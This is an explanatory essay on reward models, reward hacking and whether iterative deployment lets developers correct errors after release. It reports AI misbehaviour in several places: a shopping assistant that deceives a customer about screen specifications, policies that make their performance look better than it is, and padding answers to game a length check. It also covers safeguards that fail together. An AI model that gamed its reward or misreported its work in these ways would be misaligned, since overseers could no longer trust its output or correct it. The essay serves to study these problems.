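# Correcting reward model errors after release: the evidence for and against iterative deployment

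## Reward models, their simplifications and the correction loop

A language model is first trained to predict the next word of a text. Training on a large share of the public internet makes it continue text fluently, but it does not yet reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1, with only this initial training, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3, which had been trained further, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

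That further training requires a measure of which answers are better. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so developers use a score that is always simpler than what people want. A common defence of this practice is that use in the world exposes the resulting errors, which developers can then fix. In this approach, called iterative deployment, a developer releases systems in steps and uses what it learns from each to correct that system and the next. Whether the defence holds depends on how developers produce the scores, what the scores leave out, and what it takes to find and fix an error.

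### From comparisons to a trained model

A reward signal is any score that makes some responses more likely than others during training. The best-known method for producing one comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked between four and nine of the model's own responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

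From these comparisons, over some 33,000 prompts, the team fitted a reward model: a network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for responses that people tend to choose. The link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons in general. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

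P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. The predicted chance that a person picks A is then 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73 per cent. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a gap of three points gives about 95 per cent. Lambert points out that only the gap matters, so adding 100 to both scores changes nothing. No particular score marks a response as good, because the scores only rank responses to the same prompt against each other, and all of those responses may be bad.

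Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, which for each human choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to that choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B, and the larger penalty leads to a larger adjustment. After many thousands of adjustments, the scores match the raters' choices about as often as the raters agree with each other. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of labelers who had supplied the training data 72 per cent of the time, and those of other labelers 70 per cent of the time.

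In the last stage, the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the language model at this stage the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions, which here are responses. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model they had started with, because a reward model is only reliable on text similar to what its raters saw. If the policy is optimised too hard against the reward model, the score keeps rising while real quality falls, a problem called overoptimisation.

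A learned reward model is only one kind of reward signal. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also describes verdicts from another AI model acting as judge and results from programs that check whether code passes its tests or a sum is correct. Companies combine these signals. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT on a weighted set of signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and concedes that "each one has its quirks". Traced errors in released models involve both learned reward models and other signals. For instance, the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users had added a signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Finding the cause of a fault therefore requires knowing which signal produced it and how much weight that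 signal carried.

All these signals are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what the developer wants. Wang and colleagues describe the proxy as a compression, in which many different behaviours get the same score. A valid proof and an invented one can both end in the right answer, and a program that checks only the answer will reward them equally. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

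### What the score leaves out

Some reward model errors come from the raters. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that preference labels are judgements people make under instructions and time pressure. A rater may favour an answer because it is longer, or reward a wrong answer for sounding confident. Careful rating would not remove every error, because the usual method also makes four simplifications that remain even when every individual judgement is sound.

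A standard reward model fits one set of scores to many people, as if a single average rater had made all the choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. If these users make up 80 per cent of raters and everyone votes for the answer that suits them, the fitted Bradley-Terry scores put the answer without the grant 1.4 points ahead (the natural logarithm of 80/20). The gap is the same whether the grant is a minor convenience to the other 20 per cent or decides whether they can afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result that standard fitting ranks responses by how often they win comparisons, a voting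 rule known as the Borda count, regardless of how much each person gains or loses.

Collecting more pairwise choices would not help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result showing that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal which types of rater made them, and that a developer needs rankings of three or more responses for that. InstructGPT's contractors produced such rankings, but the training split them into pairs and fitted a single score. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged the problem and suggested that where a text affects a minority, that group's labelers should perhaps count for more.

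The second simplification is to treat a user's immediate approval as a measure of later benefit. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two versions of a small shopping assistant. One learned from ratings that a simulated customer gave straight after the conversation, the other from ratings given once the simulated customer had found out how the purchase turned out. Two hundred online participants then shopped with one or the other, and at first rated them almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, the average rating for the first assistant fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. Regret, measured by whether buyers wanted to return the item, was 64 per cent for the first assistant and 23 per cent for the second. In one exchange, the first assistant told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two televisions had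 one, when neither did. Customers in this laboratory shop could not check the specifications for themselves, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary chat, but the mechanism probably applies wherever people rate advice before acting on it.

Reward models also usually score a single response, although the person is having a conversation. Each InstructGPT training episode ended after one prompt, one response and a reward. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, argue that the best next reply need not lead to the best result. Someone who wants help with an article may get a polished introduction and conclusion that do not belong together, when a question about tone would have helped more. A question scores low if the rater judges it as an answer. Wu and colleagues instead scored each reply by simulating the turns that might follow it. When 201 people wrote documents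 with the resulting model or with conventionally trained alternatives, satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with the new model and the work took 10.4 per cent less time.

Finally, raters can only reward what they can see. If a coding assistant reports that all tests pass and the rater doesn't run them, training rewards the report whether or not it is true. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) identifies conditions under which training on feedback from raters with partial views must produce a policy that makes its performance look better than it is, goes to needless lengths to impress, or both. The proof depends on a particular mathematical model of how raters choose. The paper also shows that in some realistic cases, even a developer who knows exactly what the raters missed cannot infer from their feedback what they wanted. In practice, the missing information can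 be mundane. InstructGPT's labelers did not know where an answer would appear or how it would be used, and OpenAI stopped asking them whether outputs were "potentially harmful" because the question required too much guesswork.

The case for iterative deployment is strongest on this last gap, since real users find out whether the code runs. But a thumbs-up on a released chatbot has all four gaps, because users give it seconds after the answer, for a single turn and based on what was on the screen, and the developer then averages it over everybody. Release provides new information only to the extent that developers track something other than the kind of signal they trained on.

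### The correction loop

Correcting a reward model after release takes five steps: exposure, detection, tracing the cause, repair and verification. For example, a reward model may have learned its raters' preference for long answers, a well-known bias. Users expose the error when they ask short questions and get essays. The developer detects it through complaints or a chart of average answer length, then traces it to the comparisons in which raters chose the longer text regardless of content. To repair it, the developer can rebalance those comparisons and train again. The developer then verifies, on new conversations, that the essays are gone and that the answers have not become too short to be useful.

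Developers can shorten the loop with a rollback, which replaces the released model with an earlier version. This ends users' exposure to the error before anyone knows its cause. But the faulty comparisons are still in the training data, and the next model may learn from them too.

Retraining is a normal part of the method. Ouyang and colleagues note that the steps of collecting comparisons, fitting the reward model and training the policy can be repeated indefinitely, with new comparisons drawn from the latest policy. The correction loop is therefore feasible in principle, but it can still fail in four ways.

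An error can be silent, meaning it leaves no trace in the signals the developer watches. Users then encounter it thousands of times without the developer ever detecting it. A company that followed only the on-the-spot ratings in Liang and colleagues' shop, for example, would have seen no reason to prefer the honest assistant.

Errors can be slow to appear. The harm may build up over weeks of use, or a habit may grow slightly with each new version, so that no comparison between consecutive versions looks alarming. Even if the correction loop works perfectly once it starts, many people will already have used the model.

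The harm can be irreversible. Going back to last month's model does not restore a deleted file, recall an email, or help someone who has already acted on bad medical advice.

The model can also adapt to the check. Suppose the developer tries to fix the essays by penalising every answer above 300 words. The policy may learn to write 299 words of padding, and the chart of overlong answers will still show an improvement. Wang and colleagues call this co-adaptation of evaluator and policy, and argue that repeated rounds often leave the two with the same blind spots instead of removing them. This claim is part of a hypothesis meant to organise many separate findings, so how often it happens in released models has yet to be established. It is the hardest of the four for defenders of iterative deployment to answer, because the correction itself hides the fault.

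### Estimating the harm before repair

A rough sum shows what is at stake in the speed of the loop:

harm = responses per day × share that fail × harm per failure × days until repair + harm that nobody can undo

As a hypothetical example, a service that gives 100 million responses a day, of which 3 in every 100,000 fail in a particular way, would produce 3,000 such failures a day. There would be 9,000 failures if the repair took 3 days and 90,000 if it took 30. If each failure wasted ten minutes of somebody's time, the lost time would total 1,500 hours with the 3-day repair and 15,000 hours with the 30-day repair.

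With the same numbers, a developer who reads 10,000 test responses before release should expect to find 0.3 failures and has about a three in four chance of finding none, so testing will probably miss such faults. There are 3,000 failures on the first day of release. This favours learning from use, but the failures may still go unnoticed. If one affected user in a hundred complains, 30 complaints a day arrive among complaints about everything else.

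The estimate assumes a constant failure rate and a meaningful average harm, and both assumptions are generous. For a silent error, the number of days has no upper limit. When a model adapts to the check, the measured share of failures falls while the true share stays the same, so the developer stops counting the days too early.

When a developer can remedy the harm, halving the failure rate before release prevents as much harm as halving the repair time afterwards. This equivalence does not hold for the final term. If one failure in 10,000 does something permanent, a 3-day repair means an expected 0.9 such events and a 30-day repair means 9. Faster repair reduces the expected number, but it cannot reverse an event that has already happened, and a single severe event on the first day could do more harm than all the wasted hours.

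## OpenAI's case for learning from release, and the replies to it

A developer that accepts some harm on the first day of release needs a reason to think that release will teach it something it could not have learned with less harm. OpenAI gave its reason in 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks. The statement mentions reward models only once, in passing, but its argument is general enough to cover them, and a defence of imperfect reward signals has to rest on a similar argument.

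### The argument from continuity

The argument has four steps:

1. Progress towards AGI is continuous. OpenAI used to expect one decisive moment when AI would go from toy problems to changing the world. It now expects a series of ever more useful systems, with the first AGI as one point along the way.
2. In a continuous series, the present system is a good guide to the next.
3. Nobody can work out every future problem from theory or in a laboratory, so some of what the present system can teach comes only from real use.
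4. Releasing the present system therefore helps to make the next one safe. In OpenAI's words, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

OpenAI's case depends mainly on the claim that one system is a good guide to the next, which it does not argue for separately. Instead, it describes a world in which AGI arrives in a single jump, where developers could only practice for the jump by treating today's weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI's example is GPT-2, its 2019 language model, which it at first withheld for fear of misuse. OpenAI thinks the same difference of outlook explains the disagreement over ChatGPT's release, which people who expected a jump saw as harmful and people who expected a series of systems saw as a chance to learn.

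OpenAI also says that releasing in steps gives society time to adapt and gives people useful tools. These benefits may justify releasing a model with known faults, but they are not evidence that anyone will fix the faults.

OpenAI concedes that insights from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future systems, which weakens the claim that each system is a guide to the next. It also accepts that the risks of some future model may be unacceptable even given the benefits. In that case it might release the model only into constrained environments or to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies the model had developed, not the model itself.

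A small release can expose nearly as many kinds of error as a large one, so restricting release weakens the argument less than one might expect. If the hypothetical service with 3,000 failures a day went to only one user in a hundred, it would still fail about 30 times on the first day. But if only one affected user in a hundred complained, the developer would receive about one complaint every three days, too few to reveal a pattern. A pattern would probably emerge if the service went to trusted users who had agreed to report problems, or if staff read the transcripts.

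### What the argument needs when the fault is in a reward signal

When applied to reward model errors, the argument depends on six premises, most of which OpenAI leaves unstated. Four are needed for correction to work: the error appears in use, someone notices it, the developer can trace the cause, and the fix keeps working. The other two are that the damage in the meantime is tolerable, and that the next model is similar enough for the lesson to apply.

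Each step of the loop can act only on errors that the previous step handled successfully. If each of the four steps succeeded 90 per cent of the time, the loop would correct 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent of errors. The true figure would be higher where the developer gets several chances, since an error missed one month may be noticed the next, but lower for silent errors, because time brings no new sign of them. The other two conditions, bearable damage and a similar successor, determine whether a correction is worthwhile. The correction must justify the harm done before it, and the next model must be similar enough for the developer to apply what it learned from the model it is about to retire.

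OpenAI partly addresses most of these premises. It promises to monitor models continuously after release, and to run suites of tests throughout training and deployment, extending them as it learns. It proposes restricted release to limit damage. The 2025 statement doesn't discuss how to trace a fault back to the training signal that produced it. Its one remark about reward models is a research idea, to keep "a favorable balance" between the strength of the training signal and the model being trained, presumably to avoid overoptimisation. OpenAI also hopes that models which grasp the principles behind their instructions will be less prone to reward hacking. That might well reduce the number of reward errors, but the improvement would come from better training and wouldn't depend on release.

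### Whether a steady trend means similar models

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants companies to stop racing to build superintelligence, published a reply in a series of single-author pieces that do not speak for the whole institute. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* begins by examining OpenAI's use of the word "continuous". Forecasters normally call progress continuous when a new result falls where the past trend would have put it. OpenAI expects AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and expects the world afterwards to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s. Calling this change continuous in the sense of "on trend" would make it predictable but not manageable or safe, while calling it continuous in the sense of "slow and gradual" would contradict OpenAI's own forecast.

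OpenAI seems to mean something close to gradual, since it writes of "incrementally better capabilities" and of AI that has grown more useful "steadily over the years". This is a defensible description of the past, but it is hard to reconcile with the forecast, and MIRI's objection still holds for AGI.

Correcting reward errors after release requires models to change little in the time it takes to fix a fault, even if AI progress is not always gradual. Suppose a developer needs four months to trace an error and starts training a new model every two months. By the time it knows what to fix, it has started two more models. If it trained them the same way, they have probably inherited the fault, and the same repair will work on them. If it changed the method, the repair may no longer work. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes a similar point in *OpenAI’s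 ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). He thinks iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them, and doubts that the changes between OpenAI's systems will be that small.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks they have already differed by more than that. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, he calls the statement very good given its assumptions, but he disputes the assumptions that AI will remain a mere tool, that ordinary economic life will continue, and that progress will contain no abrupt phase changes. The first two concern the distant future more than the repair of a chatbot. But he expects competition to push people out of any process they no longer contribute to, which would affect the correction loop because it relies on people to notice faults and trace them.

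Mowshowitz uses "phase change" to mean a step between models after which the old precautions stop working or no longer match the threats. He counts GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research agent Deep Research as plausible examples. He most fears future phase changes, when greater capability may make safety methods fail just as it makes failures more dangerous.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's internal scores for log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began to resolve open mathematics problems that OpenAI had been posing to its models. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.7. Some large abilities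 thus appear suddenly even though the score falls in small steps. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

These measurements come from one company and use text from its own codebase, and Pachocki lists several weaknesses in them. For example, reasoning before answering makes a model more capable without lowering its score. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume from a smooth curve that the next model will behave like the last.

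Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little on this measure. The underlying text predictor therefore hardly changed, and OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from the later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Those later stages use reward signals, so OpenAI kept changing the part of the process that produces reward errors. This means OpenAI's own caveat about different training methods applies directly. Some lessons, such as not judging a model only by the score it was trained on, would still hold after a change of method, but the fix for a particular fault might not.

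### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, was at the company when it released GPT-2. He praised most of the 2025 statement but accused OpenAI of rewriting history. According to Nolan, OpenAI presented GPT-2 in February 2019, gave a few news outlets access to a demo, then released a partial version and, months later, the full one. Brundage considers this an early case of iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He wrote that none of the caution was based on the idea that AGI would arrive in a jump.

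Mowshowitz seems to be right about the history, and OpenAI's wording appears to have shifted slightly towards his view. In the version he quotes, the caution was "disproportionate" to the apparent power of the systems, and OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2. The statement now has "outsized caution" and "initially didn't release". The word "initially" allows for the staged release, but OpenAI still uses GPT-2 as its example of what people do when they expect a jump. GPT-2 is also the only named model that OpenAI discusses as a case of caution. If it was an instance of learning by steps, then caution and learning from release are compatible.

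Mowshowitz adds that critics at the time wanted OpenAI to release the full model openly right away. They turned out to be right that it would do no harm, but nobody knew that beforehand, and releasing it in steps let OpenAI find out while it could still switch the model off.

Brundage worries more about the burden of proof. He reads the passage as treating concerns as alarmist and setting a rule to "just keep shipping" unless there is "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". Elsewhere in the statement, though, OpenAI writes that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it wants to start work on some risks while they are still far from deployment. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had a stricter rule for the gravest risks. OpenAI would not deploy a model that reached a "High" capability threshold until it had sufficiently minimised the associated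 risks, and at the "Critical" threshold it required safeguards during development too. An internal group advises on the safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice.

So for severe dangers the burden of proof was on the developer, at least on paper. But these thresholds concern a model's capabilities, while reward errors affect its tendencies, so a model that flatters its users or pads its answers can stay below every threshold. For faults like these, Brundage's description is fairly accurate, because the developer releases the model unless somebody produces evidence against it.

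MIRI asks for much more. It holds that a company announcing that it is creating something far more intelligent than humanity, which it cannot yet control and which might cause extinction, must show that this will not happen. MIRI compares OpenAI's appeal to uncertainty with a 1954 tobacco industry advertisement and a 1997 Mobil advertisement, which both used open scientific questions to play down a danger. It also takes OpenAI's phrase about learning from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles" to imply that only building frontier models yields meaningful evidence. That reading goes too far, because the word "just" leaves room for theory and OpenAI also describes testing models with restricted capabilities in secure environments.

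The complaint about unproven assumptions is harder to answer. OpenAI believes that more intelligent AI can help to align superintelligence, but concedes that this is "not yet proven". According to MIRI, nobody knows how large the gap is between the capability needed for that work and the capability to cause a catastrophe, or whether there is a gap at all. MIRI's response also quotes a 2023 announcement in which OpenAI said that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, and that techniques such as learning from human feedback will therefore not scale to superintelligence. For reward models, this problem begins well before superintelligence, because raters who cannot see a fault will reintroduce it in each new round of comparisons.

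MIRI's standard would be far too strict for ordinary reward errors, since no developer can show in advance that a chatbot will never flatter anyone. Brundage's objection suggests a more workable rule, in which developers have to prove more when more of the possible damage would be permanent. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, would probably want more than that. He told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful behaviour before anyone has fully mitigated it, and called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". The correction loop does expose the public to errors before developers fix them, and whether that is reckless depends on how much harm the errors do and to whom.

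OpenAI has since taken on more of the burden. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety rules, so the second version's thresholds may change. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which would require evidence before training ends, and therefore before release.

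### Layers, rollback and knowing when to stop

Because no single check will catch everything, OpenAI layers its safeguards so that an accident requires all of them to fail, an approach engineers call defence in depth. These safeguards include several kinds of safety training, tests before release, monitoring after it and information security. Mowshowitz approves of the approach but doubts that the layers are independent. He argues that the skills that get a very capable model past one safeguard mostly get it past the others.

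Suppose training lets through one serious fault in ten, and each of four further safeguards also misses one in ten. If the misses are independent, one fault in 100,000 gets past all of them. Mowshowitz suggests counting the four as perhaps one effective safeguard at most. In that case, one in 100 gets through, a thousand times as many. Safeguards can miss the same faults even if the model is not clever. For example, a developer that uses thumbs-up clicks to train a model, compare new versions and monitor the model after release has only one safeguard.

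Despite all this, Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, given proper precautions. He thinks OpenAI does it mainly for business reasons, and that it is more or less a coincidence that there is also a safety case for it. He accepts that developers can often fail early and recover from misuse or from strange but non-malicious behaviour, which would include many reward errors. But he supports the approach only if the developer also uses each release to work out when to stop.

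He distinguishes closed deployment, in which the model stays on the developer's servers, from open deployment, in which anyone can download it. A closed developer can be more aggressive and still responsible because it has better options when something goes wrong, such as rollback. After an open release, a developer can publish a corrected version, but people can keep using their faulty copies. OpenAI accepts part of this point, writing that a decision to share a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) should take account of how malicious users could modify the model.

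A rollback also does not undo the indirect effects of a release. Mowshowitz notes that ChatGPT set off a surge in use of, interest in and spending on language models. A release can also help rivals imitate the model, and it strengthens the habit of shipping models as soon as they are ready. OpenAI's argument omits these effects, which leave every developer less time to find and fix faults.

In 2025 OpenAI did not say when learning from release should end, only that the risks of some future model might become unacceptable. Its later statements keep the principle but change what "deployment" covers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) defends iterative deployment based on a limited trial inside the company. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for three stages: containment during research, alignment tests and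 close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment once the public has access. This staged approach is much closer to Brundage's account of GPT-2 than to a contrast between caution and learning. It also narrows OpenAI's claim, because success with a small, closely watched group is weak evidence about errors that only millions of users would expose.

OpenAI has also made its claim about evidence more modest. Its *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes observing models in production as one of three methods, alongside fixed tests and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI writes that each method has limitations and that the three together provide stronger evidence than any one alone.

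Pachocki's post on perplexity proposes a way to decide when to stop. Developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. The Vanguard USA found no report at the time of another developer agreeing to the proposal. A week after the post, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* endorsed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already published a plan that called for common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Slower progress would allow more time for correction between models, which the continuity argument depends on, but it would not help with errors that leave no trace.

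## A mathematical model of updating an incomplete objective

OpenAI's argument depends on correcting errors before they do too much damage, but OpenAI does not specify how soon that is. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) answer this for a simplified model in which a person gives an AI system an incomplete objective. They prove that pursuing the objective indefinitely can make the person arbitrarily worse off, but that updating it often enough can keep making the person better off. The second result holds only under assumptions that a company with a released chatbot would struggle to meet.

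### Why a fixed objective eventually fails

In the model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the person cares about. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so past some point more of one means less of another. The person can change the world only through an AI agent, which the paper calls the robot, and can describe only J of the attributes to it, where J is smaller than L. The robot then keeps raising its score on those J attributes towards the maximum that resources allow.

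Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and community well-being. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so they reward only revenue and engagement. In the paper's simulation, overall utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same eventually happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

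The theorem behind this result has two conditions:

1. For every level of utility, the achievable states that reach at least that level form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
2. At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Each attribute has a floor, and this one's floor must be low enough for its loss to outweigh whatever the robot gains elsewhere.

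Utility must then eventually fall below any chosen level. If we call the states that reach that level acceptable, the first condition implies that one of them has the highest score among them on the robot's objective. The robot can raise the score further from that state by reducing an omitted attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on a counted one. No acceptable state scores that high, so the new state must be unacceptable. A robot that keeps optimising will eventually pass the best acceptable score, and utility will then be below the chosen level. The argument works for any starting point and optimisation method.

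The second condition limits what the theorem implies for real systems, because utility can fall further only if the omitted attributes have a lower floor. If those attributes can only get slightly worse, the damage is limited too. The first condition holds, given some technical assumptions, when every attribute has diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure these returns by an attribute's sensitivity, which is roughly the utility gained by spending one more unit of resources on it. Many qualities of a chatbot probably have diminishing returns. For example, a little more politeness improves a curt answer a great deal but adds little to an answer that is already polite.

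*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reaches a milder conclusion from a related model. Its agent divides a fixed amount of effort between several qualities, and responds partly to its score and partly to what the developer wants. The paper proves that qualities missing from the evaluation tend to get too little effort. For example, suppose a developer values two qualities equally, each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the score counts only one of them, at the value the developer gives it. If the score and the developer's aims influence the agent equally, it puts 80 per cent of its effort into the measured quality, where the developer would want 50. Total quality is then about 5 per cent lower than it could be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot responds only to its score, which is why its losses have no such limit.

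### A two-attribute illustration

This example is not from the paper. A person cares about two attributes, a and b, which share ten units of resources, so a + b = 10. The person's utility is ln a + ln b, but the robot's reward counts only a. Both attributes have diminishing returns, and utility falls without limit as either one approaches zero. The robot starts at a = 1 and b = 9 and keeps moving resources from b to a.

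| State (a, b) | Utility | Further move that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 9) | 2.20 | 8 units |
| (2, 8) | 2.77 | 6 units |
| (3, 7) | 3.04 | 4 units |
| (4, 6) | 3.18 | 2 units |
| (5, 5) | 3.22 | any move is a loss |
| (6, 4) | 3.18 | any move is a loss |
| (9, 1) | 2.20 | any move is a loss |
| (9.9, 0.1) | −0.01 | any move is a loss |

Following the reward helps the person at first, because they have plenty of b and very little a. After (5, 5), following it makes things worse. The last column follows from the algebra. A move of x units changes the product of a and b by x(b − a) − x², so the person gains only if x is smaller than b − a. The safe distance therefore shrinks as the state improves. At (1, 9) the robot could move almost eight units without leaving the person worse off, but at (4, 6) it could move less than two.

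### What updating requires

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person intervene at regular intervals to keep the objective, replace it or switch the robot off. This alone does not guarantee a good outcome, because in the worst case the robot destroys a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a counted one, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces omitted attributes only to free resources for counted ones.

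If the robot is efficient, the person can base the score on whichever J attributes have the highest sensitivity at each check. The robot then moves resources from attributes where they add less utility to attributes where they add more. The paper proves that, within some distance of the current state, every move that raises the score also raises utility. In the two-attribute example, adding resources at (1, 9) raises utility at a rate of 1 per unit for a and 1/9 for b, so the person bases the score on a. At (5, 5), both rates are 1/5, and the person switches the robot off.

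The guarantee depends on four further assumptions:

- **Observation.** At every check the person sees the whole state, including the attributes missing from the objective. They also know their own preferences well enough to rank the attributes and to score the counted ones correctly. The only thing they cannot do is describe everything to the robot at once.
- **Step size.** The robot's maximum speed multiplied by the time between checks must be less than the distance over which the rule works. A robot that changes the world five times as fast needs checks five times as often.
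- **Reversibility.** The paper does not list this as an assumption, but it is built into the model. Whenever the person issues a new objective, the robot can pursue it to its maximum from wherever the world then stands.
- **Control.** The robot does not hinder the person's ability to change the objective or switch it off.

Even then, the paper's guarantee of improvement holds only until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, which may happen before the person reaches the best state. Suppose three attributes share ten units, utility is the sum of their logarithms, and the person can include only one attribute in the robot's objective at a time. Starting from (1, 4.5, 4.5), the robot might move resources from only the second attribute to the first until the allocation was (2.75, 2.75, 4.5). The guarantee would end there, with utility at 3.53, although an equal split would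 give 3.61.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person can reach the best state by combining updates to the objective with a robot that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. At each check, the person includes the most and the least sensitive attributes in the objective, and the robot trades one against the other. Such a robot is hard to build because it would have to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

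### Late checks and permanent losses

The rule stops the robot before it does any harm. Developers more often react after something has gotten worse, so suppose the person in the two-attribute example keeps the same reward for one more period after the robot reaches (5, 5). If the robot moves one unit between checks, it reaches (6, 4) and utility falls from 3.22 to 3.18. The person notices and rewards b instead, and the robot returns to (5, 5) in the next period.

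If the robot moves 4.9 units between checks, it reaches (9.9, 0.1) and utility falls to about −0.01, well below its starting value of 2.20. Rewarding b for one period still brings the world back to (5, 5), but the person is worse off in the meantime.

If lost b cannot be regrown, utility stays at 3.18 after the one-unit overshoot, a permanent loss of 0.04. After the 4.9-unit overshoot, it stays at −0.01, and no new objective can raise it, because all the resources that b lost have already gone to a. The less often a person checks, the more they depend on reversibility, because there is more to restore. The case for fixing reward errors after release is therefore weakest where a system acts quickly and its effects are permanent.

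Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell conclude that designing a reward should be an interactive and ongoing process. Their results support this, because every fixed incomplete objective in their model eventually fails if the floors are low enough, while an objective that is updated soon enough can keep improving the outcome. But a company cannot use the model to judge whether its updates are frequent enough, since nobody knows the safe distance for a chatbot. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), which summarizes the paper's reviews, was positive overall but noted a concern about how well the results apply to current real-world settings. This kind of proof also can't establish how much each update helps, which would take experiments with retrained models.

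### When the person cannot see b

The assumption about observation is the hardest to meet. Suppose the person in the example can see only a, and checks after every unit of change. They see an improvement each time, so they never intervene. After eight checks the state is (9, 1), a is nine times its original level, and utility is back at 2.20. More frequent checks would not have prevented this silent failure, because the person would still have seen a increase every time.

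Seeing b late has a similar effect to a longer step. If figures for b arrive four units of change late, the person learns that the robot has reached (5, 5) when it is already at (9, 1). If users take a month to discover a harm, a developer who reads complaints every day may still be reacting to last month's harm.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws a parallel with economics, where contracts usually fail to cover every situation. The parties may not have foreseen a situation, or the contract cannot depend on a fact because nobody can observe it or a court could not verify it. Similarly, a chatbot's users may know that a piece of advice turned out badly when the developer has no way to verify this or turn it into a training signal.

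The number of qualities to check can also grow. Wang and Huang assume that each tool an agent can use adds at least one quality, and that each pair of tools that interact adds another. If every pair interacts, an agent with 10 tools has at least 55 qualities to check and an agent with 20 has at least 210. They prove that as the number of tools grows, the share of qualities the evaluation covers falls towards zero, unless the evaluation budget grows at least with the square of that number. A developer who keeps updating the reward may therefore still evaluate a shrinking share of the qualities.

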